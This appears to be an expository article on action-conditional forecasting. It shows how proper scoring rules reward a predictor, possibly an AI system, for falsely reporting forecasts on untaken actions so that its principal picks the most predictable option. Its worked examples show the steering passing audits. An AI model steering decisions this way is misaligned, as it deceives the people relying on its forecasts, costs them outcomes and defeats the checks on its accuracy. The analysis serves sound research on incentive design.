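# Why accuracy scoring rewards low-variance outcomes in action-conditional forecasts

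## Forecasts for each possible action and how they are scored

An action-conditional forecast is a probability distribution over what would happen if someone took a particular action. A surgeon gives two such forecasts when telling a patient the odds with and without an operation, and climate scientists give several when they project global temperature under different emissions paths. A decision-maker can collect a forecast for each option and choose the option whose forecast looks best. They can then check the forecaster's accuracy by comparing the forecast for that option with the result.

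Under the common scoring formulas, an honest forecast of a nearly certain outcome earns a better score, on average, than an honest forecast of an uncertain one. A forecaster who wants a high score therefore has an incentive to persuade the decision maker to choose the most predictable option, whether or not it is the best. The strength of this incentive depends on the formula and the options, and certain changes to the scoring or to how the decision maker chooses remove it.

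### One firm, two campaigns

Suppose a firm can afford one advertising campaign, either a new television campaign or a repeat of last year's mailing. It asks a forecaster for the probability that sales will reach the year's target with each. The forecaster believes the chance is 60 percent with television and 5 percent with the mailing, and reports those numbers. The firm chooses television and, at the end of the year, scores the 60 percent forecast against the sales figures. The mailing never goes out, so nobody learns whether 5 percent was a good estimate.

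The forecaster is the predictor, the person or AI system that reports the forecasts and receives the score. The firm is the principal, who hears the forecasts and chooses an action. The action menu consists of the two campaigns and the probability distribution over outcomes that each would bring about. A decision rule turns the reported forecasts into a choice. The firm followed the simplest one, the max rule, under which the principal takes the action whose forecast looks best to it. If the outcome is yes or no and the principal wants yes, that is the action with the highest reported probability of yes. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, also allow rules that turn the forecasts into a lottery over the actions.

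The firm needs two forecasts, even though it will see only one year's sales, because a single forecast can be impossible to get right if people act on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic. Suppose policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing reliably prevents the cases. Then a high forecast leads to few cases and a low forecast leads to many, so no single forecast is correct. Making two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, avoids this problem because the number of cases under a given policy no longer depends on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant. The simplest way to ensure this is for the forecast to affect the outcome only through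 the action. In the firm's case, a pessimistic forecast for television must not lower the sales staff's morale once the campaign is running.

Forecast-invariance guarantees that a correct set of forecasts exists. Getting the predictor to report it is the job of the scoring rule.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the observed outcome into a number. Higher scores are better in Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), but Waghmare and Ziegel point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) that most recent work treats the score as a penalty, so lower is better.

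Obvious scoring formulas can reward exaggeration. Suppose the firm pays its predictor whatever probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so that a report of 60 percent earns 0.6 if sales reach the target and 0.4 if they do not. A predictor who believes 60 percent and reports it honestly expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but would expect 0.6 by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery reject this "linear score" for density forecasts, despite its intuitive appeal, because it encourages similar exaggeration. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the search for rules that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs began with Brier's work in 1950.

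A scoring rule is proper if an honest report maximizes the expected score whatever the predictor believes, and strictly proper if only the honest report does. A rule that gives a score of 1 when the outcome the forecast favored occurs, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. Under this rule, a predictor who believes an outcome is 60 percent likely gets the same expected score by reporting 90 percent. A rule that gives the same score whatever happens is also proper, but it gives the predictor no incentive to report honestly.

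All proper rules for a yes-or-no outcome share one geometry. Write p for the reported probability of yes and q for the probability that the predictor believes. The predictor receives S(p,1) if the answer turns out to be yes and S(p,0) if it is no, and so expects

S(p,q) = q S(p,1) + (1 − q) S(p,0).

Now hold the report p fixed and let q vary. The expected score traces a straight line. Each possible report has its own line, and properness means that at any belief q the highest line is the one that belongs to the honest report, p = q. The honest expected score, written G(q), is therefore the upper edge of a whole family of straight lines, and such an edge never bends downward. In mathematical terms, G is convex. The line for the report p touches G at the point q = p and nowhere rises above it, so it is the tangent to G at that point:

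S(p,q) = G(p) + G'(p)(q − p),

where G'(p) is the slope of G at p. If G has a corner at p, any slope that keeps the line below the curve will do. With more than two outcomes, p and q become lists of probabilities and the product becomes a sum over the outcomes.

A principal can choose any convex function G and pay a forecaster who reports probability p the amount G(p) + (1 − p)G'(p) if the outcome is yes and G(p) − pG'(p) if it is no. Gneiting and Raftery prove rigorously that every such rule is proper and that every proper rule has this form, except irregular ones with some infinite scores. If G has no straight segments, the rule is strictly proper. The result goes back to John McCarthy in 1956 and the statistician Leonard Savage in 1971, though McCarthy (1981) recalled that Gleason had found an error in the 1956 paper for the case of two outcomes.

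The picture also shows what a false report costs. At the belief q the honest predictor sits on the curve, and the predictor who reports p sits below it, on the tangent drawn at p. The vertical gap between them is the divergence, d(p,q) = G(q) − S(p,q). Turned around, this gives the split on which the whole subject rests:

S(p,q) = G(q) − d(p,q).

G(q) depends on how predictable the outcome is, and the divergence depends on how wrong the report is. An honest report reduces the divergence to zero but does not change G(q). The negative of G(q), called generalized entropy, measures how uncertain the outcome is, although Gneiting and Raftery use that name for G itself.

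Suppose the forecasts for the two campaigns are scored with the Brier score, written as the negative sum of the squared errors for yes and no, so that G(q) = −2q(1 − q). The honest forecast for television, q = 0.6, has an expected score of −0.48. If the predictor reports 80 percent instead, the score is −0.08 if sales reach the target and −1.28 if they miss it. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, these give an expected score of −0.56, which is 0.08 lower than the honest forecast's. The honest forecast for the mailing, q = 0.05, has an expected score of −0.095. This expected penalty is about a fifth of the one for television, although the predictor is no more skilled or honest about the mailing.

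Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because otherwise the "intrinsic predictability" of the situations gets mixed up with the forecasters' performance. Weather is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others, so a mediocre forecaster in a steady climate may outscore a good one in a changeable climate. This makes it harder to rank forecasters fairly, but it doesn't tempt either forecaster to lie, because neither can change the weather.

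### When the forecast picks the action

The classical theory assumes that forecasters cannot influence the event they predict. According to Boeken and colleagues, McCarthy's 1956 paper assumes this of both the forecaster and the principal. McCarthy's own example shows why the assumption looked harmless. As he later described it, a client pays a weatherman for probabilities and has a payoff that depends on both the action taken and the weather. The client can use the forecast to choose an action, but that choice doesn't affect the weather. The chance of rain is the same whether or not the client brings an umbrella, so the forecast can be checked against the weather either way.

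A firm runs an advertising campaign to change the outcome, whereas carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. Chen and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm (2010) with first formalizing the incentive problem this creates. In their model, a single expert advises a principal who follows the max rule.

For each action a, the predictor reports p(a) and believes q(a). If the principal takes a, the predictor's expected score is G(q(a)) − d(p(a), q(a)). This is the same split as before, except that the action now depends on the reports. The weatherman's forecast could change only the divergence, because it had no effect on the weather. The firm's predictor can also change the first term, because its reports determine which action the principal takes and therefore which q(a) applies.

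The other change is that forecasts for actions the principal does not take are never checked against an outcome. Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager who must hire one of two developers and wants to know how likely each is to finish on time. Once the manager has hired one, the predictions about the other become counterfactuals and cannot be scored. Such a forecast incurs no divergence penalty, however false it is, and can affect the predictor's score only through the decision rule.

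Either change would do less harm alone. If the principal could check every forecast, a lie that shifted the choice would be penalized. If the forecasts did not influence the choice, a lie about the action not taken would go unpenalized but would also gain the predictor nothing. The firm faces both changes. Suppose the predictor reports 2 percent for television and, truthfully, 5 percent for the mailing. Under the max rule, the firm sends out the mailing. The predictor's expected score rises from −0.48 to −0.095, while the firm's chance of reaching its target falls from 60 percent to 5 percent. The predictor is not penalized for the false television forecast because the television campaign never runs.

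This is steering, which means misreporting forecasts to change which action the principal takes. It is hard for the principal to detect because the only forecast the firm can compare with its sales is an honest one. If this happened every year, the predictor's record would look excellent. In the terms of Boeken and colleagues, the forecasts are observationally correct, meaning right about every action the principal might actually take after hearing them, but counterfactually incorrect, meaning wrong about an action the reports have ruled out.

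### What the predictor wants and knows

The predictor has no stake in the firm's sales. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption about their experts, who care which action is chosen only because it affects their payment. A consultant who held shares in the firm would have a motive to favour television. McCarthy proposed a similar stake for a different purpose, to get the weatherman to run the experiments that the client would run in his place. He suggested that the client sell the weatherman the business and add a fair side bet on the weather. Real advisers often have mixed motives, but assuming indifference sets these aside, so any incentive to favour one action must come from the score.

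The predictor is also risk neutral, meaning that it maximizes its expected score regardless of how much the score may vary. This assumption loses little generality, since a principal who knows the predictor's attitude to risk can usually adjust the payments to cancel it. It also rules out caution, which makes people prefer predictable outcomes, as the cause of steering. A risk-neutral predictor steers because G is higher for some beliefs than for others.

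The most demanding assumption is that the predictor knows how its reports determine the choice. The principal sets the decision rule and the scoring rule in advance, the predictor understands both, and the principal later observes the outcome correctly. Without that knowledge, the predictor can't be sure that a false report will steer the choice. If the firm's director overrules the forecasts and buys the television time anyway, the report of 2 percent is scored, and its expected score is about −1.15, compared with −0.48 for an honest report. With these figures, lying raises the predictor's expected score only if it thinks the lie is at least 64 percent likely to work.

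## Expected score and outcome entropy under the log, Brier and spherical rules

Scoring rewards steering because the honest expected score, G(q), is higher for some actions than for others. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, counts the log, Brier (quadratic) and spherical rules among the most popular. These rules differ in how much the expected score rises with each step towards certainty, and when an action has more than two possible outcomes, they can rank the same two actions in opposite orders.

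### The three formulas

Suppose an action can end in any of n outcomes. The predictor believes that outcome i has probability qᵢ and reports pᵢ. If outcome i occurs, the three scores are

log: S(p,i) = ln pᵢ

Brier: S(p,i) = −(1 − pᵢ)² − (the sum of pⱼ² over every other outcome j) = 2pᵢ − Σpⱼ² − 1

spherical: S(p,i) = pᵢ / √(Σpⱼ²)

where Σ stands for a sum over all n outcomes.

The log score depends only on the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. Bickel credits Shuford and colleagues (1966) with proving that no other proper rule has this property when there are more than two outcomes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that developers train large language models by minimizing the negative of the log score. The log score has no lower limit, so a predictor who gives zero probability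 to an outcome that occurs scores minus infinity. The Brier score runs from −2 to 0 and the spherical score from 0 to 1.

Weighting each score by the belief qᵢ and adding up gives S(p,q), and putting q in place of p then gives G(q). For the log rule this takes one step:

S(p,q) = Σqᵢ ln pᵢ

G(q) = Σqᵢ ln qᵢ

For the Brier rule, the terms Σpⱼ² and 1 do not depend on which outcome occurs, and the beliefs qᵢ add up to 1, so both terms pass through the averaging unchanged:

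S(p,q) = 2Σqᵢpᵢ − Σpᵢ² − 1

G(q) = 2Σqᵢ² − Σqᵢ² − 1 = Σqᵢ² − 1

For the spherical rule, the denominator is the same whatever the outcome:

S(p,q) = Σqᵢpᵢ / √(Σpᵢ²)

G(q) = Σqᵢ² / √(Σqᵢ²) = √(Σqᵢ²)

The divergence, G(q) − S(p,q), is Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² for the Brier rule, the squared distance between report and belief. For the log rule it is Σqᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under the spherical rule, the expected score is the length of the belief vector times the cosine of the angle between the belief and report vectors, which is why *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the rule as a measure of cosine similarity. When the report is honest, the angle is zero and the expected score is √(Σqᵢ²), which reaches its maximum of 1 when the predictor is certain.

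The firm's honest forecasts are 60 percent for television and 5 percent for the mailing. Under the log rule, their expected scores are −0.673 for television and −0.199 for the mailing. Under the spherical rule, the expected scores are 0.721 and 0.951.

Minus G for the log rule is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For the Brier and spherical rules, minus G is a generalized entropy. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) propose that a function qualifies as a generalized entropy if learning something never raises it on average. Minus G always meets this condition because G is convex. Suppose a predictor thinks the chance of rain is equally likely to be 20 percent or 80 percent. Its honest forecast is 50 percent, with an expected Brier score of −0.5. Once it learns which chance is right, its expected score rises to −0.32 in either case.

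### Which of two actions is more predictable

The sum Σqᵢ² is the probability that two independent runs of the same action would end in the same outcome. For the television campaign it is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The Brier rule's G is Σqᵢ² − 1, and the spherical rule's G is √(Σqᵢ²). *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) likewise writes both in terms of the length of the probability vector. Both values of G increase with Σqᵢ², so the two rules always rank single actions in the same order.

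Entropy is a different function of the probabilities, and the log rule can rank the options in the opposite order. Suppose a shop must choose a courier for a parcel, and the outcome is the day it arrives. The steady courier is equally likely to deliver on Monday or Tuesday. The fast courier has a 75 percent chance of delivering on Monday and a 2.5 percent chance of delivering on each of the next ten days.

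| Courier | Σqᵢ² | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (two days at 50%) | 0.500 | −0.693 | −0.500 | 0.707 |
| Fast (one day at 75%, ten at 2.5%) | 0.569 | −1.138 | −0.431 | 0.754 |

Under the log rule, a predictor would do better if the shop chose the steady courier, but under the Brier or spherical rule it would do better if the shop chose the fast one.

The ten late days are the reason. If the shop lumps them together as "late", the fast courier's forecast is 75 percent Monday and 25 percent late. Its expected log score is then −0.562 and its expected Brier score is −0.375, both better than the steady courier's. Splitting "late" into ten equally likely days lowers the log score by 0.25 × ln 10 = 0.576, which is the probability of a late delivery times the uncertainty about which late day it will be. The same split lowers the Brier score by only 0.25² × 0.9 = 0.056,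 because the Brier rule squares the probability of the group and because the uncertainty among equally likely outcomes can never exceed 1 on the Brier scale, however many there are. A long tail of unlikely outcomes therefore lowers the expected score a great deal under the log rule and only a little under the other two.

The predictor's incentive can therefore reverse depending on what the principal records. The log rule favors the steady courier if the shop records the exact day, but all three rules favor the fast one if it records only whether the parcel came on Monday. None of the formulas uses the order of the days, so a parcel one day late counts the same as one ten days late, and a numerical outcome can have low entropy without having low variance.

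The agreement between the Brier and spherical rules also breaks down when the predictor is unsure which action the principal will take, because the predictor then compares averages of G. Suppose one set of reports leads the principal to an action with a 14.6 percent chance of yes. Another set leads to a gamble, with equal chances of an action that has a 50 percent chance of yes and an action whose outcome is certain. The forecast for whichever action the principal takes is accurate in every case. The Brier rule gives both sets of reports an expected score of −0.25. The spherical rule gives 0.866 for the single action and 0.854 for the gamble, while the log rule gives −0.416 and −0.347. A predictor would therefore choose the gamble under the log rule, avoid it under the spherical rule and be indifferent under the Brier rule.

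Such conflicts may be rare in ordinary use. Bickel studied a related problem, how the rules rank forecasters who have answered the same question, once the answer is known. In five years of a multiple-choice examination at Stanford, 1,030 students gave a probability to each of four possible answers. The rank correlation between the students' total scores, where 1 would mean an identical order, was 0.991 between the Brier and log rules, 0.992 between spherical and log, and 0.997 between Brier and spherical. The agreement was looser in an older experiment that Bickel cites, in which 72 people forecast stock prices over ten sessions. There the correlation between Brier and log ranged from 0.768 to 0.938. The people in both studies were not looking for cases where the rules differ, but a predictor that can steer the outcome has a reason to do so.

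### Putting the rules on one scale

A gain of 0.4 points under one rule can't be compared directly with a gain of 0.4 under another, because each rule's scale is arbitrary. According to Bickel, Toda proved in 1963 that a strictly proper rule remains strictly proper after a linear transformation (multiplying by a negative number turns the score into a penalty). For example, an honest forecast of a coin flip scores −0.693 under the log rule with natural logarithms and −1 with logarithms to base 2, which Chen and Waggoner call the usual choice. A predictor that cares only about its score would give the same reports either way. The scale matters only if the predictor weighs its score against something else, such as a fine for lying.

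Adding a constant is also harmless, but adding a bonus that depends on the outcome is not. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) points out that two rules that differ only by such a bonus have the same divergence, so a misreport lowers the expected score by the same amount under both. The bonus does change G, the expected score of an honest forecast. If outcome i carries a bonus of bᵢ, G rises by Σqᵢbᵢ, which favors actions that make outcomes with larger bonuses more likely.

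One natural unit for comparing the rules is the gap between an honest forecaster's expected score when the outcome is certain and when all n outcomes are equally likely. For the log, Brier and spherical rules, the expected scores are 0, 0 and 1 when the outcome is certain, and −ln n, 1/n − 1 and 1/√n when every qᵢ = 1/n. The gaps are therefore ln n, 1 − 1/n and 1 − 1/√n.

| Number of outcomes | Log: ln n | Brier: 1 − 1/n | Spherical: 1 − 1/√n |
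|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.293 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.816 | 0.999999 | 0.999 |

Bickel divides by these gaps, so that under every rule a report of ignorance earns 0 and a correct report of certainty earns 1, and argues that any scale without this property "seems difficult to justify." The rescaled rules still penalize errors differently. With two outcomes, a predictor who claims certainty and is wrong scores −3 on the rescaled Brier rule, −2.41 on the rescaled spherical rule and minus infinity on the log rule. Shares of the gap are a fair way to compare how much an honest predictor gains from a more predictable action, but they are a poor guide to how much a lie lowers the score when someone checks it.

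The table also shows that only the log rule's gap keeps growing with the number of outcomes. Under that rule, halving a list of equally likely outcomes earns 0.693 points whether the list has two entries or a million. Under the Brier rule, halving a list of a million earns a millionth of a point. The next table starts from a million equally likely outcomes and gives the share of the total gap the predictor earns at each stage of narrowing them down.

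| Equally likely outcomes | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1,000,000 to 100 | 67% | 1% | 10% |
| from 100 to 2 | 28% | 49% | 61% |
| from 2 to 1 | 5% | 50% | 29% |

When the outcome is described in detail, a predictor with a log score gets most of the possible gain by steering towards an action that rules out most of the possibilities, even if a hundred remain. With a Brier score, that step barely raises the expected score, and large gains require an action that leaves one or two outcomes with most of the probability.

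### Steps towards certainty in a yes-or-no forecast

For a yes-or-no outcome, all three rules rank actions the same way, by how far the probability is from 50 percent. They differ in how they spread the reward over the range from a coin flip to certainty. The shares in each column below add up to 100, apart from rounding.

| Probability of yes | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 50% to 25% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
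| from 25% to 5% | 52% | 56% | 55% |
| from 5% to 1% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| from 1% to 0 | 8% | 4% | 3% |

A predictor that could steer the principal from an action with a 50 percent chance of yes to one with a 25 percent chance would gain most under the spherical rule and least under the log rule, with each gain measured as a share of the gap between the rule's expected scores at 50 percent and at certainty. For a move from 5 percent to 1 percent, the gain would be largest under the log rule and smallest under the spherical rule.

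The slope of G explains the difference. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability q of yes, the slopes are

log: G'(q) = ln(q/(1 − q))

Brier: G'(q) = 4q − 2

spherical: G'(q) = (2q − 1)/√(q² + (1 − q)²)

The size of each rule's slope, divided by the rule's gap in expected score between 50 percent and certainty, is the percentage of that gap the predictor gains for each percentage point that the probability q moves away from 50. At 25 percent this is 1.6 for the log rule, 2.0 for Brier and 2.2 for spherical. At 5 percent the log rule has the steepest slope, at 4.2 against 3.6 for Brier and 3.2 for spherical, and at 1 percent the figures are 6.6, 3.9 and 3.4. The Brier slope never exceeds 4 and the spherical slope never exceeds about 3.4, but the log slope grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. The log rule's total gain is still finite, and only 8 percent of its gap remains between 1 percent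 and certainty.

These differences reflect different views of which errors matter. Gneiting and Raftery, following work by Schervish in 1989, show that a proper rule for a yes-or-no outcome amounts to a weighted collection of simple decisions. In each decision, a person can insure against a loss and should do so only if the chance of the loss exceeds the ratio of the price to the loss. There is one decision for every ratio between 0 and 1, weighted by the curvature of G at that ratio. The Brier rule weights all ratios equally, while the log rule gives the ratio q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without bound near 0 and 1. For example, someone who can insure for 2 percent of the loss should do so if the chance is 5 percent but not if it is 1 percent. Distinguishing the two chances is worth money to that person, and the log rule gives such decisions heavy weight.

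A principal who worries about rare disasters therefore has a good reason to use the log rule, which penalizes a careless forecast of 1 percent more severely than the Brier rule does. But the log rule also favors nearly certain actions over fairly safe ones more strongly, relative to the gap.

### More extreme beliefs under any strictly proper rule

The reward for predictability extends beyond these three rules. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for a setting where a forecast can influence the outcome by any route, not only through a principal's choice of action. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and its readers consider that forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. A forecast is a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it, and there may be several. In this example, 10, 60 and 90 percent are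 all fixed points.

An honest predictor that could choose among these three forecasts would receive G at the one it chose. The theorem says that a fixed point which is a weighted average of other fixed points never has the highest score. For the proof, let the belief q be the average of other available beliefs r₁, r₂ and so on, with positive weights c₁, c₂ and so on that add up to 1. Because the rule is strictly proper, G is strictly convex, and therefore

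G(q) < c₁G(r₁) + c₂G(r₂) + …

The right-hand side is an average, and an average can't exceed every number that goes into it, so at least one of the beliefs r₁, r₂ and so on must score higher than q. Likewise, in the rain forecast above, a predictor who learns which of several beliefs is correct gains on average, so at least one of those beliefs must score higher than the blend.

In the bank example, 60 percent is an average of 10 percent and 90 percent, with weights of three eighths and five eighths, so under any strictly proper rule at least one of the two outer forecasts scores higher than the middle one. Under the Brier rule, both outer forecasts score −0.18 and the middle one scores −0.48. Because the outer forecasts tie, the score gives the predictor no reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank open to the one that nearly guarantees its collapse. The theorem compares only honest forecasts.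 Oesterheld and colleagues also show that when forecasts influence outcomes in this open-ended way, the forecast with the best score is usually not a fixed point.

The proof doesn't depend on how the beliefs became available, so it also applies to an action menu, where the available beliefs are the honest forecasts for each action. If one action amounts to tossing a coin between two others with different outcome distributions, at least one of those two always gives the predictor a higher expected score than the toss.

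For yes-or-no outcomes, the theorem implies the stronger result that from any belief q strictly between 0 and 1, the score rises all the way to 0, all the way to 1, or in both directions. This is because q is a weighted average of any lower belief and any higher belief, so at least one of the two must score higher than q. If even one lower belief does not score higher than q, every higher belief must.

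Under a symmetric, strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is higher the further their probability of yes is from 50 percent. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule symmetric if relabeling the outcomes leaves the score unchanged, as it does for the log, Brier and spherical rules. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means that G(r) = G(1 − r), where G(r) is the expected score of an honest forecast of r. If r is further from 50 percent than q is, then q lies between r and 1 − r, so it is a weighted average of the two. Since G is strictly convex and has the same value at r and 1 − r, G(q) must be lower than G(r). Without symmetry, the expected score may rise in only one direction. For example, if G(q) = q², which is strictly convex, the score rises steadily as yes becomes more likely, even from 10 percent to 50.

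If G were flat, every action would have the same honest expected score, and the predictor would gain nothing by steering. No strictly proper rule has a flat G, because a flat G coincides with its tangents everywhere, so a false report would have the same expected score as an honest one.

Similar reasoning covers any number of outcomes. Every belief is an average of the n beliefs that are certain of a single outcome. Those n beliefs all have the same score under a symmetric rule, so certainty scores highest. The uniform forecast is the average of all the relabelings of any other forecast, so it scores lowest. The gap between these two scores, which Bickel uses as a unit, therefore spans the whole range of honest scores under each of the three rules.

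Between those extremes, comparing running totals of each action's probabilities, ordered from largest to smallest, shows when the choice of symmetric rule makes no difference. If one action's total is at least as large as the other's at every step, and larger at some step, then the other action's forecast is an average of relabelings of the first one's, and every symmetric, strictly proper rule gives the first a higher expected score. With two outcomes, one action always meets this condition unless the two forecasts are equally far from 50 percent. For the couriers, the first two totals are 50 and 100 percent for the steady one, and 75 and 77.5 percent for the fast one. The fast courier's total is larger at the first step but smaller at the second, so the log rule can favor the steady courier while the Brier and spherical rules favor the fast one.

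## Two actions and a yes-or-no outcome

The smallest case that allows steering has two actions and an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Othman and Sandholm used such a case in 2010 to show how accuracy scoring can mislead a principal, and later papers have repeatedly used their numbers.

Action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25, and the predictor knows both probabilities. The principal wants success and follows the max rule, so if the predictor reports honestly, the principal takes action 1. The predictor's expected log score is then ln 0.5 = −0.693, since a forecast of 50 percent gets the same score whether the action succeeds or fails.

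Now suppose the predictor reports 20 percent for action 1 and the true 25 percent for action 2. The principal takes action 2, and the expected log score rises to 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562. Hudson (2024) retells the example with the log rule in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Boeken and colleagues use a single-term Brier score, which gives figures half the size of those below.

| Rule | Honest reports, action 1 taken | False report, action 2 taken | Steering gain |
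|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.693 | −0.562 | 0.131 |
| Brier | −0.500 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| Spherical | 0.707 | 0.791 | 0.083 |

The lie does not lower the predictor's score because the principal never takes action 1. If the principal did, the false report would lower the expected log score by 0.223. Any report below 25 percent works equally well. A predictor unsure that the principal will obey would choose a figure just under 25 percent, which limits the expected loss in score if the principal takes action 1.

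The principal loses half its chance of success. If a success is worth $1 million, the lie costs the principal $250,000 on average.

Hudson describes the predictor as steering towards the "lower variance action". A yes-or-no outcome with probability q of yes has variance q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for action 1 and 0.1875 for action 2. The variance peaks when q is 50 percent and falls evenly on both sides, so with two outcomes the lower-variance action always scores better under a symmetric rule.

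### When the predictor gains

The same lie works on longer menus. The predictor picks the action it would most like the principal to take, reports that one truthfully, and reports zero for all the others. The principal takes the favored action, and the predictor receives the full G for it with no divergence. The predictor can't do better than this, because its expected score for any action is G minus a divergence, and a divergence is never negative. Therefore

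steering gain = (the highest G(q(a)) on the menu) − G(q(a*)),

where a* is the action with the highest true chance of success. The gain is zero when a* is also the most predictable action.

The formula needs a small correction if the most predictable action is certain to fail. A truthful report of zero can't exceed the other reports, so the predictor has to report a slight chance of success to get that action chosen. It loses 0.0002 points under the Brier rule by reporting 1 percent, and less by reporting a smaller chance.

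With two actions and a symmetric rule, the predictor gains by steering exactly when the two chances of success add up to less than 100 percent, because it can then be more confident that the worse action will fail than that the better one will succeed. Othman and Sandholm's figures add up to 75 percent, and those for the firm's two campaigns add up to 65 percent. An investor choosing between start-ups with a 20 percent and a 10 percent chance of success has the same problem. A doctor choosing between drugs that work for 90 and 60 percent of patients does not, because the drug that works more often is also the more predictable one.

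How much this matters depends on the choices a principal usually faces. Suppose each action's chance of success is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100 percent. With honest forecasts, the principal succeeds two thirds of the time on average. With a predictor that steers whenever it gains by doing so, the principal succeeds half the time, the same as when choosing by coin toss. This is because the predictor favors the same action if the chances of success and failure are swapped for both actions. For every case where the favored action succeeds 90 percent of the time, there is an equally likely case where it succeeds 10 percent of the time.

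### Why a better formula is hard to find

Othman and Sandholm also asked whether another scoring rule could remove the incentive, and they gave short proofs of three results on the question.

The most ambitious goal would be a score that makes honesty about every action the predictor's only best choice. No such score exists if the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the same reports always lead to the same action. Suppose two sets of forecasts, P and Q, both lead to action 1 and agree about it, but disagree about action 2. For instance, P could be 50 percent for action 1 and 25 percent for action 2, while Q is 50 and 10. A predictor who believes P and one who believes Q expect the same score from reporting Q, because they agree about the only action the principal takes. If honesty is the only best choice, the predictor who believes P expects more from reporting P than from reporting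 Q, and so expects more from honesty than the predictor who believes Q does. The same reasoning with P and Q exchanged shows that the predictor who believes Q expects more from honesty than the one who believes P, which is a contradiction.

The max rule allows pairs like P and Q, and so does every other deterministic rule. Suppose there are two possible forecasts for action 1 and three for action 2, and no such pair exists. Then each forecast for action 1 leads to action 1 alongside at most one of the forecasts for action 2. At most two of the three forecasts for action 2 can therefore ever lead to action 1, so at least one leads to action 2 with either forecast for action 1. The two resulting combinations both lead to action 2, agree about it, and disagree about action 1, so they are such a pair, which contradicts the assumption.

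*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends this result to lotteries that give some action zero probability, provided the forecast for that action can change without changing the lottery. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) concludes that strict honesty about everything requires a principal who gives every action a nonzero probability.

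The principal doesn't need a truthful forecast for an action it rejects, as long as it rejects the right one. Othman and Sandholm therefore consider a weaker goal, which they call quasi-strict properness. In Chen and Kash's version, a truthful report must have the highest expected score, and any other report with the same expected score must be truthful about the action the principal takes.

Under the max rule, a score can meet this weaker goal only if G, the honest expected score, rises with the chance of success. Suppose G were lower at some high chance of success than at some lower one. On a menu of two actions with those chances, the predictor would understate the better action's chance so that the worse one was chosen, earning the higher G. So G can never fall as success becomes more likely. It also can't be equal at two different chances of success, because G must be strictly convex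 to keep the predictor truthful about the action taken, and a strictly convex curve with the same height at two points falls somewhere between them.

The third result is that no symmetric rule, including the three common ones, can meet even the weaker goal. A symmetric rule has G(0.25) = G(0.75), so its G cannot be strictly increasing over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

The principal cannot make honesty the best strategy by penalizing suspiciously low reports for the actions it rejects. Boeken and colleagues, generalizing another of Othman and Sandholm's results, show that honesty earns the highest score only if the score depends on the forecasts for rejected actions solely through the choice they lead to. A penalty for reporting less than 25 percent for action 1 would also fall on a predictor who sincerely believed that action 1 was hopeless.

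An asymmetric rule does work, and Othman and Sandholm give one for the max rule. Hudson explains that a principal might be reluctant to use one because a symmetric rule, which treats all outcomes alike, doesn't require the principal to state how much it values each of them. This helps little with a yes-or-no outcome, since the principal only has to name the outcome it wants. It matters more when there are many outcomes, and Hudson is concerned with AI predictors whose users would struggle to write down everything they value.

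Chen and Kash build a quasi-strictly proper score for a principal who always takes the action whose chance of success is furthest from 50 percent, a decision rule they describe as strange. Their score is a rescaled version of the symmetric Brier score. A predictor rewarded by the Brier score is therefore giving ideal advice to someone who wants a predictable result and doesn't care whether it is success or failure.

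### Checked and unchecked forecasts

In Boeken and colleagues' terms, the reports of 20 and 25 percent are observationally correct but counterfactually incorrect, like the false reports about the firm's campaigns. The Brier score is observationally strictly proper in this example, because any report that earns the highest expected score is right about the action the principal takes. But it is not counterfactually proper, because earning that score requires a false forecast for action 1.

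Suppose the principal faces this choice 1,000 times. The steering predictor forecasts a 25 percent chance of success each time, about 250 of the attempts succeed, and its average Brier score is about −0.375. An honest predictor would forecast 50 percent each time, see about 500 successes, and average −0.5. Both records are well calibrated, meaning that the forecast probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. An auditor who compared the scores would prefer the steering predictor, even though the principal gets about 250 fewer successes with it. More data of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident. To find the false forecast, the auditor needs results from action 1, either from trying it or from someone else who has.

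The paper's example is a traffic forecast. Traffic jams are hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. A forecaster who wants a good score can announce a terrible jam on Route A, so that all the drivers take Route B. The forecaster then gets a good score for accurately forecasting Route B and is never penalized for the false forecast about Route A.

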